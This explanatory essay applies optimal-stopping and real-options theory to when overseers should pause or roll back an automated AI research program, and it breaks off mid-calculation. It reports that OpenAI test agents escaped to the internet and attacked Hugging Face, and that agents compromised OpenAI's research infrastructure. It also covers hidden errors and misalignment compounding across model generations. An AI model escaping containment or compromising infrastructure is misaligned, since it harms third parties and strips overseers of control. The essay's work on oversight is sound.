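# When to halt an automated AI research program: optimal stopping and real-options analysis

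## What it means to halt an automated research program

In an automated AI research program, AI agents (language models that run in a loop with access to tools) propose, run and write up most of the work, and later work builds on earlier results. The people overseeing it can let it continue, pause it or return it to an earlier saved state at any moment, but they usually have to choose without knowing whether its results contain a serious unnoticed mistake. Statisticians and economists have studied similar choices since the 1940s. Optimal stopping is the study of when to end an ongoing process, and real-options analysis is a way to estimate the value of keeping a choice open.

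Small versions of such a program already exist. Fortune (2026) reported on "autoresearch", a system that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built to speed up the training of a small language model. In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, and the same 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. According to the blogger kfchou, the agent forms a hypothesis, edits the training code, saves the new version, trains for five minutes and reads off a score. If the score improved, the next experiment starts from the new version; otherwise the agent resets the code and tries something else. The loop repeats about twelve times an hour until somebody stops it.

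At a larger scale, agents produce output faster than people can review it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave commercial coding agents a field of research, access to the literature and an instruction not to stop. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. After a few weeks they had produced enough material for 45 papers, which would have taken months to review in full. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Their fields were optimization theory and physical science, and the subscriptions cost $800 a month. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a future in which thousands of agents share a pool of computing power and work on many questions at once, while a human issues calls for proposals instead of setting tasks.

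AI laboratories have partly automated their research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of newly merged code in May 2026, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. Full automation is still some way off. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported in November that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, but they can read less and less of the work involved.

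### Continue, pause or roll back

Continuing means letting the agents keep building on everything they have produced so far. This preserves the pace, any lead over rivals and the flow of new results, some of which will test the old ones. A less visible drawback is that if an earlier result is wrong, every further week adds work that depends on it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes an arrangement in which automated research goes forward while people evaluate the output and step in only when they find a problem. Under that arrangement, the program continues without anyone having to decide that it should.

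A pause stops new work and keeps existing results, usually so that the overseers can learn whether the program contains a hidden error, a serious mistake that ordinary checks have not revealed. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a small example. An agent had submitted a study reporting 91.7% accuracy. After a warning about another group of papers, it audited its own study, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the study. Without the leak, the accuracy was 64.6%, which was not statistically significant. A program is contaminated if its current results depend on a hidden error. The overseers' suspicion, written *p*, is the probability they assign to the program being contaminated. An audit is a check for contamination during a pause, and its sensitivity, written *s*, is the probability that it flags a contaminated program.

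The loss from a pause is whatever the world or the laboratory gives up because useful results arrive later, including any lead that passes to a rival. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory alone would mostly change who the front-runner is. A pause also doesn't remove a contaminated result, so if the audit misses the error, work resumes on the same flawed base.

A rollback returns the program to a checkpoint, an earlier saved state, and discards all work done since, including good work. Karpathy's loop rolls back many times a night and loses little, because each reset discards only five minutes of training and the failure is immediately visible in the score. Rolling back a hidden error discards more work, because the score looks fine and the agent keeps the change. The overseers must discover the error some other way, then date it well enough to pick a checkpoint from before it entered.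 Even then, the rollback cannot undo the publication of a paper or the release of a model. The agents may also make the same mistake again, since they are unchanged.

### Halting research and delaying deployment

Halting an automated research program means stopping new research, whether by a pause or a rollback. This differs from delaying deployment, in which a laboratory withholds a finished model from customers but can continue the research that produced it. A delay protects the public from the model and postpones its benefits, but it does not stop an error inside the program from spreading, because the next experiments still use the flawed result. A halt stops errors from accumulating in this way, but anything the laboratory has already released stays in use.

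The difference mattered in a case from the summer of 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found a way onto the internet, and that about 700 of them joined in attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A later launch date would not have prevented the harm, because it came from internal testing.

OpenAI halted only part of its research after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20, it temporarily shut down a service that its training runs relied on. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. On August 7, it placed further restrictions on one class of model, Astra. Computing power for that class fell by 59.2% in the following week, but increased allocations to other models offset about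 85% of the drop, so the program as a whole barely slowed. Halting one line of work contains a hidden error only if the error has not already spread to other lines.

### Four ideas from statistics and economics

A stopping rule specifies whether to continue or stop for each state of the evidence. A cook who tastes the beans every ten minutes and takes them off the heat once they are soft is following one. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the theory to a problem at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which the statistician Abraham Wald solved. In Wald's (1945) *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, the investigator first decides what risk of each wrong choice to accept, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. For an automated research program, the two wrong choices are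 halting a sound program and continuing a contaminated one.

Many proposed thresholds for AI research are not stopping rules in this sense, because no action follows when a program crosses them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes its two thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". In addition to a trigger, a credible pause must specify what lifts it and who adjudicates, according to Anthropic.

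Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Travellers pay for it when they buy a refundable ticket. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea for irreversible choices about the environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry did so independently in the same year. In finance, Stewart Myers began a parallel line of work, known as real options, in 1977, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck published a textbook on it in 1994.

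The OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through a forest that its owner can preserve or convert to farmland. Conversion is permanent. If the owner preserves the forest now, the total benefit will be 320 should it turn out to be valuable and 60 should it not, while preserving now and converting later yields 140 either way. Take even odds. A commitment to preserve forever is then worth (320 + 60)/2 = 190. An owner who waits, learns which case holds and then picks the better course gets (320 + 140)/2 = 230. The difference of 40 comes entirely from being able to switch after learning. In general, for two later courses of action with uncertain payoffs *A* and *B*,

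option value = E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*]),

where E stands for the expected value. The first term lets the decision-maker choose after the uncertainty clears, and the second makes them choose before. The result is never negative.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that the environmental and financial versions both reduce to this expression. He concluded that the option to wait has value only because the decision-maker learns while waiting and can still change course in response. A pause in which nobody audits anything and nothing else improves therefore delays the program without creating option value.

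The value of information is how much learning before deciding improves the expected outcome. A house buyer pays for a survey because it might stop the purchase; if the buyer would sign regardless, the survey is worth nothing to the decision. The value of information is closely related to option value. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that in an all-or-nothing choice, the Arrow–Fisher–Henry option value can never exceed the value of information in the whole problem.

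The value of waiting before a decision depends on the quality of the information that waiting will bring. *Costly Sequential Experimentation and Project Valuation* (Thijssen and Bregantini, 2017) models a health service that can adopt a new treatment, abandon it or keep paying for a clinical trial. The best rule is to adopt the treatment when belief that it is good rises above an upper threshold, abandon it when belief falls below a lower one, and keep testing in between. Noisier trial results bring the thresholds closer together and make waiting less valuable, whereas in standard real-options models greater uncertainty about payoffs makes waiting more valuable. If results arrive late enough, it can be best to decide immediately, whatever the initial belief. Similarly, doubt about a research program is a reason to pause it for an audit only if the audit can resolve that doubt.

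In the statistics of lifetimes and failures, hazard is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For a light bulb still working tonight, the daily hazard is the chance that it fails tomorrow. Small hazards add up over time, so if each month of agent work carries a 2% chance of introducing a serious error, the chance of at least one within a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. If ordinary checks never catch errors of that kind, overseers should raise their estimate of the chance that one exists from zero to about 21.5% over the year, even if they see nothing go wrong.

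### Why a textbook investment is a poor guide

Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the standard account, in which a firm can recover little of what it spends on building a factory but can delay building while it waits for news about prices and costs. The firm should therefore require more than a bare expected profit before committing, though research overseers cannot apply this advice without adapting it.

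A factory owner sees a loss when the price of the product falls, but the worst loss in an automated research program may leave no trace when it occurs. Clymer and colleagues warn that automation could compromise AI development in ways that are hard to notice and hard to reverse.

The loss also grows because a bad result can enter everything built on it, whereas a bad factory does not make the next factory worse. Anthropic raises the possibility that rare misalignment in today's models (behavior at odds with what their developers intend) compounds as models build their successors. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that models trained on similar data share their errors, so a blind spot in a few popular models can spread to a whole literature. Agents from the same model family may then review one another's work and miss the same errors.

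Finally, stopping and continuing can both be irreversible, unlike in the textbook model, where a firm cannot undo an investment but can safely wait. A laboratory that stops may never regain its lead. One that continues may embed an error that restoring a checkpoint cannot fix, and a field that no longer trains people to follow its results cannot quickly train them again when it needs them. The OECD finds the same structure in climate policy, where money spent on emissions control cannot be recovered and warming during a delay cannot be reversed. The advice to keep options open does not help in such cases, because each choice closes some of them. The decision depends on the size of the two losses and on how fast each choice produces knowledge.

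Few works model this exact decision. Most model a related one, such as when to deploy a risky technology or when to launch a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people. Their mathematics carries over where both decisions involve a belief that changes with evidence, a loss from waiting, and a step that is hard to undo. It applies poorly where a model assumes that harm is detected as soon as it occurs, or where it puts all the risk into a single launch, because a research program takes on some risk every week.

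There are five views on when to halt. Some argue that modest suspicion is enough, because contamination may be permanent while a pause usually is not. Others would continue in order to learn, because a running program produces much of the evidence about whether it is sound, and a halt cuts this off. A third group would move fast and pause late. They argue that delay is harmful throughout, and that a month of safety research achieves most when the advanced system is already there to study. A fourth group would let the program run under a monitor until an alarm sounds, then roll it back to a checkpoint from before the trouble began. A fifth group argues that overseers should set the conditions for halting in advance, because people in the middle of a race will find reasons to go on.

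## When to continue, pause or roll back: a worked example

Suppose an automated research program has produced a batch of results, and its overseers must decide whether to build on them. The figures below are illustrative round numbers, and nobody has measured them for a real program.

Using the results gains 10 if they are clean and loses 90 if they are contaminated. A rollback discards them and yields 0. Pausing for an audit reduces the payoff by 1, which accounts for both the checking and the delay. The audit passes every clean program and flags a contaminated one with probability *s*, its sensitivity. The overseers roll back the program if the audit flags it and continue otherwise.

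### The choice without an audit

If the overseers simply continue, they gain 10 with probability 1 − *p* and lose 90 with probability *p*, where *p* is their suspicion. The expected value is

10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 10 − 100*p*.

A rollback is worth 0, so continuing is better when *p* is below 10%. Continuing is worth 5 on average when *p* is 5%, and −10 when *p* is 20%. The cut-off is low because one contaminated program cancels the gains from nine clean ones.

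### What an audit adds

If the overseers suspect contamination with a probability of 20% and the audit has a sensitivity of 0.8, then out of 100 such programs, 80 are clean and 20 are contaminated. The audit flags 16 of the contaminated programs and misses 4. The overseers continue with the remaining 84, gaining 800 from the clean programs and losing 360 on the four misses. Subtracting 100 for the audits leaves 340, or 3.4 per program, which is better than either rolling back (0) or continuing without an audit (−10).

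In general, a pause with an audit is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*(1 − *s*) − 1.

Pausing for the audit is worth 90*ps* − 1 more than continuing. The audit avoids a loss of 90 when the program is contaminated and the audit catches it, but it lowers the payoff by 1 every time. Pausing is therefore better than continuing when *p* exceeds 1/(90*s*). It is better than rolling back, which is worth 0, when *p* is below 9/(100 − 90*s*).

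At *s* = 0.8, these two thresholds are 1/72 and 9/28. The overseers should continue when their suspicion is below 1.4%, pause and audit between 1.4% and 32%, and roll back above 32%. At *s* = 0.3, the thresholds are 1/27 and 9/73, so the range for pausing shrinks to between 3.7% and 12.3%.

If the pause costs *c* instead of 1, the same steps give thresholds of *c*/(90*s*) and (10 − *c*)/(100 − 90*s*). The table gives the range of suspicion in which pausing is best. The overseers should continue below that range and roll back above it. Where the entry is "never", they should continue below 10% suspicion and roll back above 10%.

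| Audit sensitivity *s* | Pause and audit if the pause costs 1 | Pause and audit if the pause costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 1.1% to 90% | 3.3% to 70% |
| 0.8 | 1.4% to 32.1% | 4.2% to 25% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% to 16.4% | 6.7% to 12.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% to 12.3% | never |
| 0.2 | 5.6% to 11.0% | never |
| 0.1 | never | never |

The upper threshold is much more sensitive to audit quality than the lower one. Going from a perfect audit to one that catches 80% of contaminated programs barely changes when to start pausing, but it lowers the rollback threshold from 90% to 32%. The threshold falls because a heavily suspected program is still too risky to use after passing an imperfect audit. At *s* = 0.8, if suspicion starts above 35.7%, it remains above 10% even after the program passes. The overseers would then roll back regardless of the audit's result, so the audit would have no value.

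Doctors use the same three-way rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the first threshold, treats without testing above the second, and tests only between the two. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's effects.

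### Perfect and imperfect information

The value of information determines when pausing stops being worthwhile. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and Chick, 2025) defines the standard terms for medical research. The expected value of perfect information is what a decision-maker would gain by removing all uncertainty before acting. The expected value of sample information is the gain from removing only some of it, as a trial does. Subtracting the cost of the trial from the expected value of sample information gives the expected net benefit of sampling.

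In the example, perfect information is worth 90*p* when suspicion is below 10%, because the overseers would otherwise continue and the information would let them avoid continuing a contaminated program. Above 10%, they would otherwise roll back, so the information is worth 10(1 − *p*) for preventing the rollback of a clean program. Its value peaks at 9, when suspicion is exactly 10% and the overseers are indifferent between continuing and rolling back.

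An imperfect audit is also worth most at that point, where its value is 90 × 0.1 × *s*, or 9*s*. If 9*s* is less than the cost of the pause, *c*, no level of suspicion justifies an audit. The sensitivity *s*, which is the share of contaminated programs the audit catches, must therefore be above *c*/9. That means above 1/9 if the pause costs 1, and above 1/3 if it costs 3. If the pause costs 9 or more, even a perfect audit isn't worth it.

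As review weakens or the pause cost rises, the range of suspicion that justifies a pause shrinks and then disappears, while the ranges that justify rollback and continuing grow. With a pause cost of 1 and 20% suspicion, the best choice is to pause for an audit at *s* = 0.8 but to roll back at *s* = 0.3. At 3% suspicion, the weaker audit is no longer worthwhile, so the program should continue. Someone who thinks audits catch little therefore has a reason to oppose pauses, but should also be quicker to discard results under serious suspicion.

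### A larger possible loss

Some hidden errors would cause a loss much larger than 90, such as errors in a system that many people relied on. Suppose the loss is *L*, with the gain still at 10 and the pause at 1. Without an audit, the overseers should roll back once *p* exceeds 10/(10 + *L*). With an audit, they should pause once *p* reaches 1/(*Ls*) and roll back once it exceeds 9/(10 + *L*(1 − *s*)). The next table uses a sensitivity of 0.8, except in its last column.

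| Possible loss | Cut-off without an audit | Pause and audit | Lowest sensitivity at which a pause can be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 4.2% to 56.3% | 13.3% |
| 90 | 10% | 1.4% to 32.1% | 11.1% |
| 300 | 3.2% | 0.4% to 12.9% | 10.3% |
| 900 | 1.1% | 0.14% to 4.7% | 10.1% |

A tenfold increase in the loss lowers the suspicion at which a pause becomes worthwhile from 1.4% to 0.14%, and the rollback threshold from 32% to under 5%. It hardly changes how good the audit has to be. If the stakes are high and the audit is poor, it is better to roll back sooner, because an audit that misses most errors gives little protection however bad those errors are.

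In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for AI agents that act on stored information. In their example, an agent saved a shipping address 60 days ago. It can use the address unchecked to send routine documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. As the possible loss grows and the chance of error stays the same, the best choice moves from proceeding to checking to declining without a check. In the research example, at a suspicion of 5% and *s* = 0.8, the overseers should continue if the loss is below 25, audit if it is between 25 and 850, and roll back without an audit if it is above 850. If the audit were perfect and took few enough resources, rolling back without one would never be the best choice, because passing the audit would leave no risk.

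Wang and colleagues also built a system that chooses checks this way and tested it on simulated tool-use tasks. It spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. Each check concerned a single fact, such as an address, which is much easier to verify than a body of research.

### Wald's two boundaries

The example so far allows only one audit, but Wald's method lets an investigator keep collecting evidence. QuantEcon traces the method to a navy captain who objected that firing a fixed number of test rounds was wasteful. He said an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was clearly better or worse.

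*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents the solution, the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the investigator calculates how many times as likely the evidence so far is under one hypothesis as under the other. The investigator accepts the first hypothesis if this ratio crosses one boundary, accepts the second if it crosses the other, and otherwise takes another observation.

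Let α be the accepted chance of rolling back a clean program and β the accepted chance of continuing a contaminated one. Wald's formulas put the boundaries at (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With α = 5% and β = 1%, the overseers would roll back once the evidence was about 20 times more likely under contamination, and continue once it was 95 times more likely under a clean program. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

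A year later, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick's *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949) treated the general case, in which the decision-maker can stop and choose among several actions or gather more information at a cost. The investigator can then derive the boundaries directly from the costs of the mistakes. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* shows that this version is equivalent to Wald's test, with the boundaries on the probability ratio restated as boundaries on belief. When either mistake costs 25 and each observation costs 1.25, the investigator should keep sampling while belief is between 25.6% and 79.4%. In simulations where the first hypothesis was true, this rule took 2.8 observations on average and gave the right answer 80% of the time. Doubling the cost of an observation made decisions quicker and less accurate.

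QuantEcon also proves that sampling is never worthwhile if one observation costs at least the product of the two losses divided by their sum. In the research example, wrongly continuing loses 90 and wrongly rolling back forgoes 10, so the limit is (90 × 10)/(90 + 10) = 9, which is also the peak value of perfect information.

Repeated audits can justify pausing at much higher levels of suspicion. Suppose each audit costs 1 and has its own independent chance of catching an error. A flag proves there is an error, because there are no false alarms, while each pass lowers suspicion further. The lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one rises. At *s* = 0.8, auditing is better than an immediate rollback up to a suspicion of 81%, compared with 32% for a single audit. At *s* = 0.3, the limit rises from 12.3% to 22.8%. The minimum sensitivity is still 1/9, because repeating an audit doesn't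 help if a single one isn't worthwhile.

These gains depend on the audits being independent. *TRACE* (2026), which uses Wald's test to decide when an AI agent should stop gathering evidence, also makes the simplifying assumption that each round adds evidence independently of the others. If a second audit has the same blind spot as the first, it costs another 1 and leaves suspicion unchanged.

### The health-technology model

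Thijssen and Bregantini combine Wald's approach with real options. In their main numerical case, adopting a new treatment is worth 40 if it is better than the existing one and 20 if it isn't. Keeping the existing treatment is worth 30. Without a trial, the health service should adopt the new treatment if it is more than 50% confident that it is better. With a trial that costs 3 a year, it should keep testing while its confidence is between 20% and 79%. The trial replaces the single cut-off with two, as the audit does in the research example.

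Noisier trial results narrow this range and lower the project's value, but they can either speed up or delay the decision. Each result is less informative, so reaching a given level of confidence takes longer, but the health service also needs less confidence before it stops.

Both effects appear in the research example with repeated audits, where the pause first becomes longer and then disappears as the audits get less sensitive. At a suspicion of 20%, the overseers should continue after the program passes two audits if the sensitivity is 0.8, and after it passes six if the sensitivity is 0.3. If the sensitivity is 0.2, they should roll back immediately without an audit.

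Slow results also narrow the range. In Thijssen and Bregantini's main case, a delay of a tenth of a year reduces it to between 20.6% and 78.6%, and a delay of three tenths appears to eliminate it. An audit that takes months to produce its first finding could fail in the same way, even if it would eventually find the error.

They also apply the model to robot-assisted prostate surgery. The trial was so cheap compared with the possible benefits that the best rule was to keep testing while confidence was between 0.6% and 89%. Simulated trials reached a decision in about a month when the robot was worth its price, but some ran for centuries when it wasn't. The calculation assumes that patients lose no health while a better treatment awaits approval. The equivalent loss in a research program is the benefit forgone during a delay, and leaving it out would make every pause look less harmful than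 it is.

Stopping rules of this kind can lengthen a trial as well as shorten it. Flight and colleagues applied one to data from three completed British trials. A trial on broken upper arms could have ended with 42% fewer patients, while a trial of speech therapy after a stroke should have had 75% more. The expected benefit to the health service rose by 6.7% in the speech therapy case and by less than 0.3% in the other two. A better stopping rule adds little if the choice is close or the evidence already strongly favours one option.

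### What the example leaves out

The example covers a single decision about one batch of results. Real overseers can continue this week and pause for an audit next week, though suspicion grows as unaudited work accumulates. The example also assumes that a rollback always works and carries no penalty. If it carried a penalty of 5, the overseers should choose it over continuing without an audit only when their suspicion exceeds 15%.

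False alarms make audits less useful. Suppose the audit also flags 10% of clean programs, and the overseers roll those back too. At *s* = 0.8 and a cost of 1, the range of contamination probabilities at which pausing is best shrinks from 1.4–32.1% to 2.7–29.6%. At *s* = 0.3, it is only 7.1–11.1%. A pause can now be worthwhile only if the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate exceeds *c*/9. An audit that flags 30% of contaminated programs and 25% of clean ones would not justify a pause even at a cost of 1.

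Assuming a fixed sensitivity can also make audits look less useful than they are. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many medical tests return a score, and that the best cut-off for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Threshold models that ignore this lead to too little testing. Auditors who grade their concerns could likewise act on weaker warnings when they already had reason to worry, which would make a pause worthwhile over a wider range than the tables show.

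The example fixes the loss at 90, but in a running program the loss grows as new work builds on the error, so the right choice can change even if suspicion doesn't. At a suspicion of 5%, an increase in the loss from 20 to 30 changes the right choice from "continue" to "pause and audit". Contamination can also begin partway through, whereas Wald's test assumes that the truth stays the same throughout. *A Bayesian change-point detection approach to the economic evaluation of risky projects* (Bregantini, Schmitt and Thijssen, 2024) uses a method designed for conditions that change at an unknown time, again in medicine.

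Finally, the overseers may disagree about *p*, but this matters less when the audit is good. At *s* = 0.8, an overseer who puts *p* at 3% and one who puts it at 30% should both want to pause. At *s* = 0.3, the first should continue and the second should roll back.

Shared evidence can narrow such gaps. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) describes a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which shows that people who agree on what is possible will reach similar views after seeing enough of the same data. Hidden errors provide little such data, and people may also disagree about what an audit can detect. Suppose two overseers both start with a 20% probability that a program is contaminated, and it passes the audit. The one who believes the audit catches 80% of contaminated programs lowers that probability to 4.8% and would continue. The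 other, who believes it catches 30%, lowers it only to 14.9%, which is still above the 10% cut-off for using the results.

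## The case for halting early

People who would halt on modest suspicion argue that a pause lets overseers learn more before deciding whether to continue or roll back, whereas another month of work can make a rollback impossible. An overseer who expects to learn something soon may therefore have good reason to pause, even when continuing looks better on current evidence.

### Committing now or waiting for the truth

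Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument about developing land also applies to the worked example, where the payoffs are 10 for clean results, −90 for contaminated ones and −1 for a pause. Suppose suspicion is 5%, a decision to build on the results is irreversible, and a pause of one period will reveal whether the results are contaminated. Committing now has an expected value of 5, as before.

An overseer who waits will use the results if they are clean and roll them back if they aren't, which is worth

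0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 − 1 = 8.5.

A decision-maker who ignored the fact that they would later learn the truth would choose wrongly. They would expect a pause to lower the payoff by 1 and leave them with the same choice, for a total of 4, so they would commit and take the 5. The gap between 4 and 8.5 is the option value, which here equals the value of perfect information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, describe it as a tax that the decision-maker should add to the irreversible step to correct for ignoring future information.

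A positive option value doesn't always justify waiting. At a suspicion of 1%, the option value is only 0.9, which is less than the loss from pausing, so the overseers should go ahead even though they can't reverse the decision. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note because another economist had confused the option value with the net advantage of waiting, which can be negative. They point out that Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as lowering the benefit of an action, not as a veto. The decision-maker still weighs that lower benefit against the costs.

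Much of the confusion arises because environmental and financial economists use the same name for slightly different measures. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows that the environmental measure is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. The financial measure is the net value of waiting if one will learn in the meantime. At a suspicion of 5%, the environmental measure is 4.5 and the financial measure is 8.5 − 5 = 3.5.

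### If the overseers can clean up afterwards

The argument weakens if the overseers can reverse the damage. Suppose they can fully undo the use of contaminated results at a loss of *r*. Building first and cleaning up if necessary is then worth 9.5 − 0.05*r*, which is better than pausing when *r* is below 20. That limit is twice the gain from a clean program, but the overseers would incur the loss only one time in twenty. In general, building first is better when *r* is below 1/*p*, so the limit is 50 at a suspicion of 2% and 10 at a suspicion of 10%.

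Pausing and cleaning up both cost more the longer it takes to find out whether a suspected error is real. Suppose a pause costs 1 a month, while cleanup costs 15 after one month of further work and 45 after two. If the chance of an error is 5%, continuing to build has the higher expected payoff when the answer takes one month (8.75 against 8.5), and pausing has the higher expected payoff when it takes two (7.5 against 7.25). The case for halting early is therefore strongest where errors multiply, because the cost of cleanup then grows faster than the cost of delay. Those who would run the program until an alarm sounds need to address how much of the work a laboratory can technically undo.

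### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of slow adoption

Overseers rarely learn the whole truth from one pause. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns gradually whether a new technology is dangerous. Each sector of the economy can keep the old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. A disaster occurs if the new technology turns out to have harmful uses. Every sector using it then suffers damage, and some cannot switch back.

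The damage is proportional to how productive the technology has become, because the same capabilities serve good and harmful uses. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which does more harm when a better system produces it.

Let μ be the current probability that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, and λ the yearly hazard rate of that disaster if so. As long as no disaster occurs, Bayes's rule lowers μ at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and the disaster, if it is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Twenty years without a disaster lower μ to 8.4%, and forty lower it to 3.3%.

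A planner who wants the best outcome for society switches a sector once

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

*Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the outputs of the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, and ρ is the planner's discount rate. The sector's damage is δ times the output of the new technology, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster strikes, and the bracket is the total that a sector unable to switch back would lose from then on.

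Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4%, *g*ₒ at 2% and η at one half, and let δ range from 1 to 5 across sectors. They try two growth rates for the new technology. Their rule gives the following dates, with the remaining probability of a disaster in brackets.

| Sectors that have switched | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The first | year 18 (9%) | year 9 (14%) |
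| Half | year 35 (4%) | year 48 (2%) |
| All | year 43 (3%) | year 59 (1%) |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. With the slower technology, no sector switches for 18 years, half of them switch over the next 17 years, and the rest over the following 8. The damage the planner can risk is roughly inversely proportional to the probability μ, so halving μ when it is already small lets many more sectors switch than the first few years of good news did.

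Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier but takes 16 years longer to reach every sector. It takes longer because the technology's potential damage also grows faster, and because its benefits lie further in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of their total value. As the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, the optimal level of adoption falls to zero.

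Private firms would adopt the technology sooner because they bear only part of the damage. In an example where a firm bears only the square root of the damage to society, the slower technology reaches every sector after about 31 years instead of 43. A laboratory that would bear only part of the loss from a contaminated program has the same reason to halt too late. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a "regulatory sandbox" can improve on leaving firms alone. It lets sectors with low potential damage choose when to adopt the technology and bars the others until a set date. In research, this would mean letting low-stakes lines of work run while pausing those whose results go into powerful systems.

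The model understates how much a research program would lose by waiting. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so the planner loses only current output by holding back, whereas halting research would stop the improvement.

The model also assumes that people notice a disaster when it happens, so years without one are reassuring. Critics of a pause often reason this way. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) observes that three years after a 2023 open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, AI is much more capable, humans are still around and unemployment is only 4.3%. Even in Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, three years without a disaster would lower the probability of disaster only from 20% to 17.7%. Such years are even weaker evidence against hidden errors, because ordinary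 checks miss them.

### The power to halt may expire

We have assumed so far that an overseer who does not halt today can always halt tomorrow. Two writers doubt this, although both discuss pausing AI development as a whole rather than a single program.

Grace (2026), in *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, replies to people who want to pause AI at some point, but not yet. They worry that an early pause would use up a limited supply of "pausing credit", and, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they expect a later one to give safety researchers more capable AI to work with. Grace answers that stopping takes time, and the danger grows meanwhile. She also expects one pause to make the next easier by creating mechanisms for pausing and showing that it is possible. Finally, she argues that people can't tell how dangerous new models are, so by the time they are confident, they will have waited too long.

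*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) adds reasons why a halt gets harder as AI improves. Human-level AI would be so profitable that companies and their lobbyists would fight any attempt to stop. It would also speed up work on more powerful AI, probably more than work on safety, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person in a garage could then do research that used to take a team of PhDs, an authority would struggle to find violators. And a plan made beforehand might no longer suit a world that such AI had already transformed.

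Some developers plan to build up a lead over their rivals and then use it to pause for safety at the last moment. Dickens also doubts that they will judge the risk fairly when that moment comes, because pausing would mean a certain loss of profit, and perhaps of the lead, to avoid a catastrophe that is uncertain.

The overseers of a single research program will probably remain able to shut down their agents quickly, but they may lose the ability to do without them. OpenAI's restrictions in August 2026 are a mild early example, because most of the computing power taken from one class of models went to other models.

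Neither writer offers data on how fast the power to halt is declining, and some recent events suggest that it isn't declining. In the comments on Grace's post, one reader cited the US government's controls on Anthropic's model Fable as evidence that a government can act quickly once alarmed. Others replied that those controls restricted use of the model but not further development, and that an international agreement could take years to negotiate and another two to take effect.

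The main counterpoint, which Dickens himself raises, is that the political will to pause may grow faster than the profits from continuing if AI starts to take people's jobs, since the public already dislikes it. He hopes this will make a later pause much easier, but doesn't think it's a reason to put off trying. Laboratories may also be growing more willing to slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as expecting voluntary slowdowns to become common until laboratories share safety standards.

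### A weak audit now or a better one later

The disagreement over timing comes down to a trade-off between the quality of an audit and the chance of still being able to hold it. Suppose suspicion is 8%. An audit today would catch 30% of contaminated programs, and better tools will later raise this to 80%. A pause with an audit is worth 90*ps* − 1 more than continuing, so

an audit now gains 90 × 0.08 × 0.3 − 1 = 1.16, and
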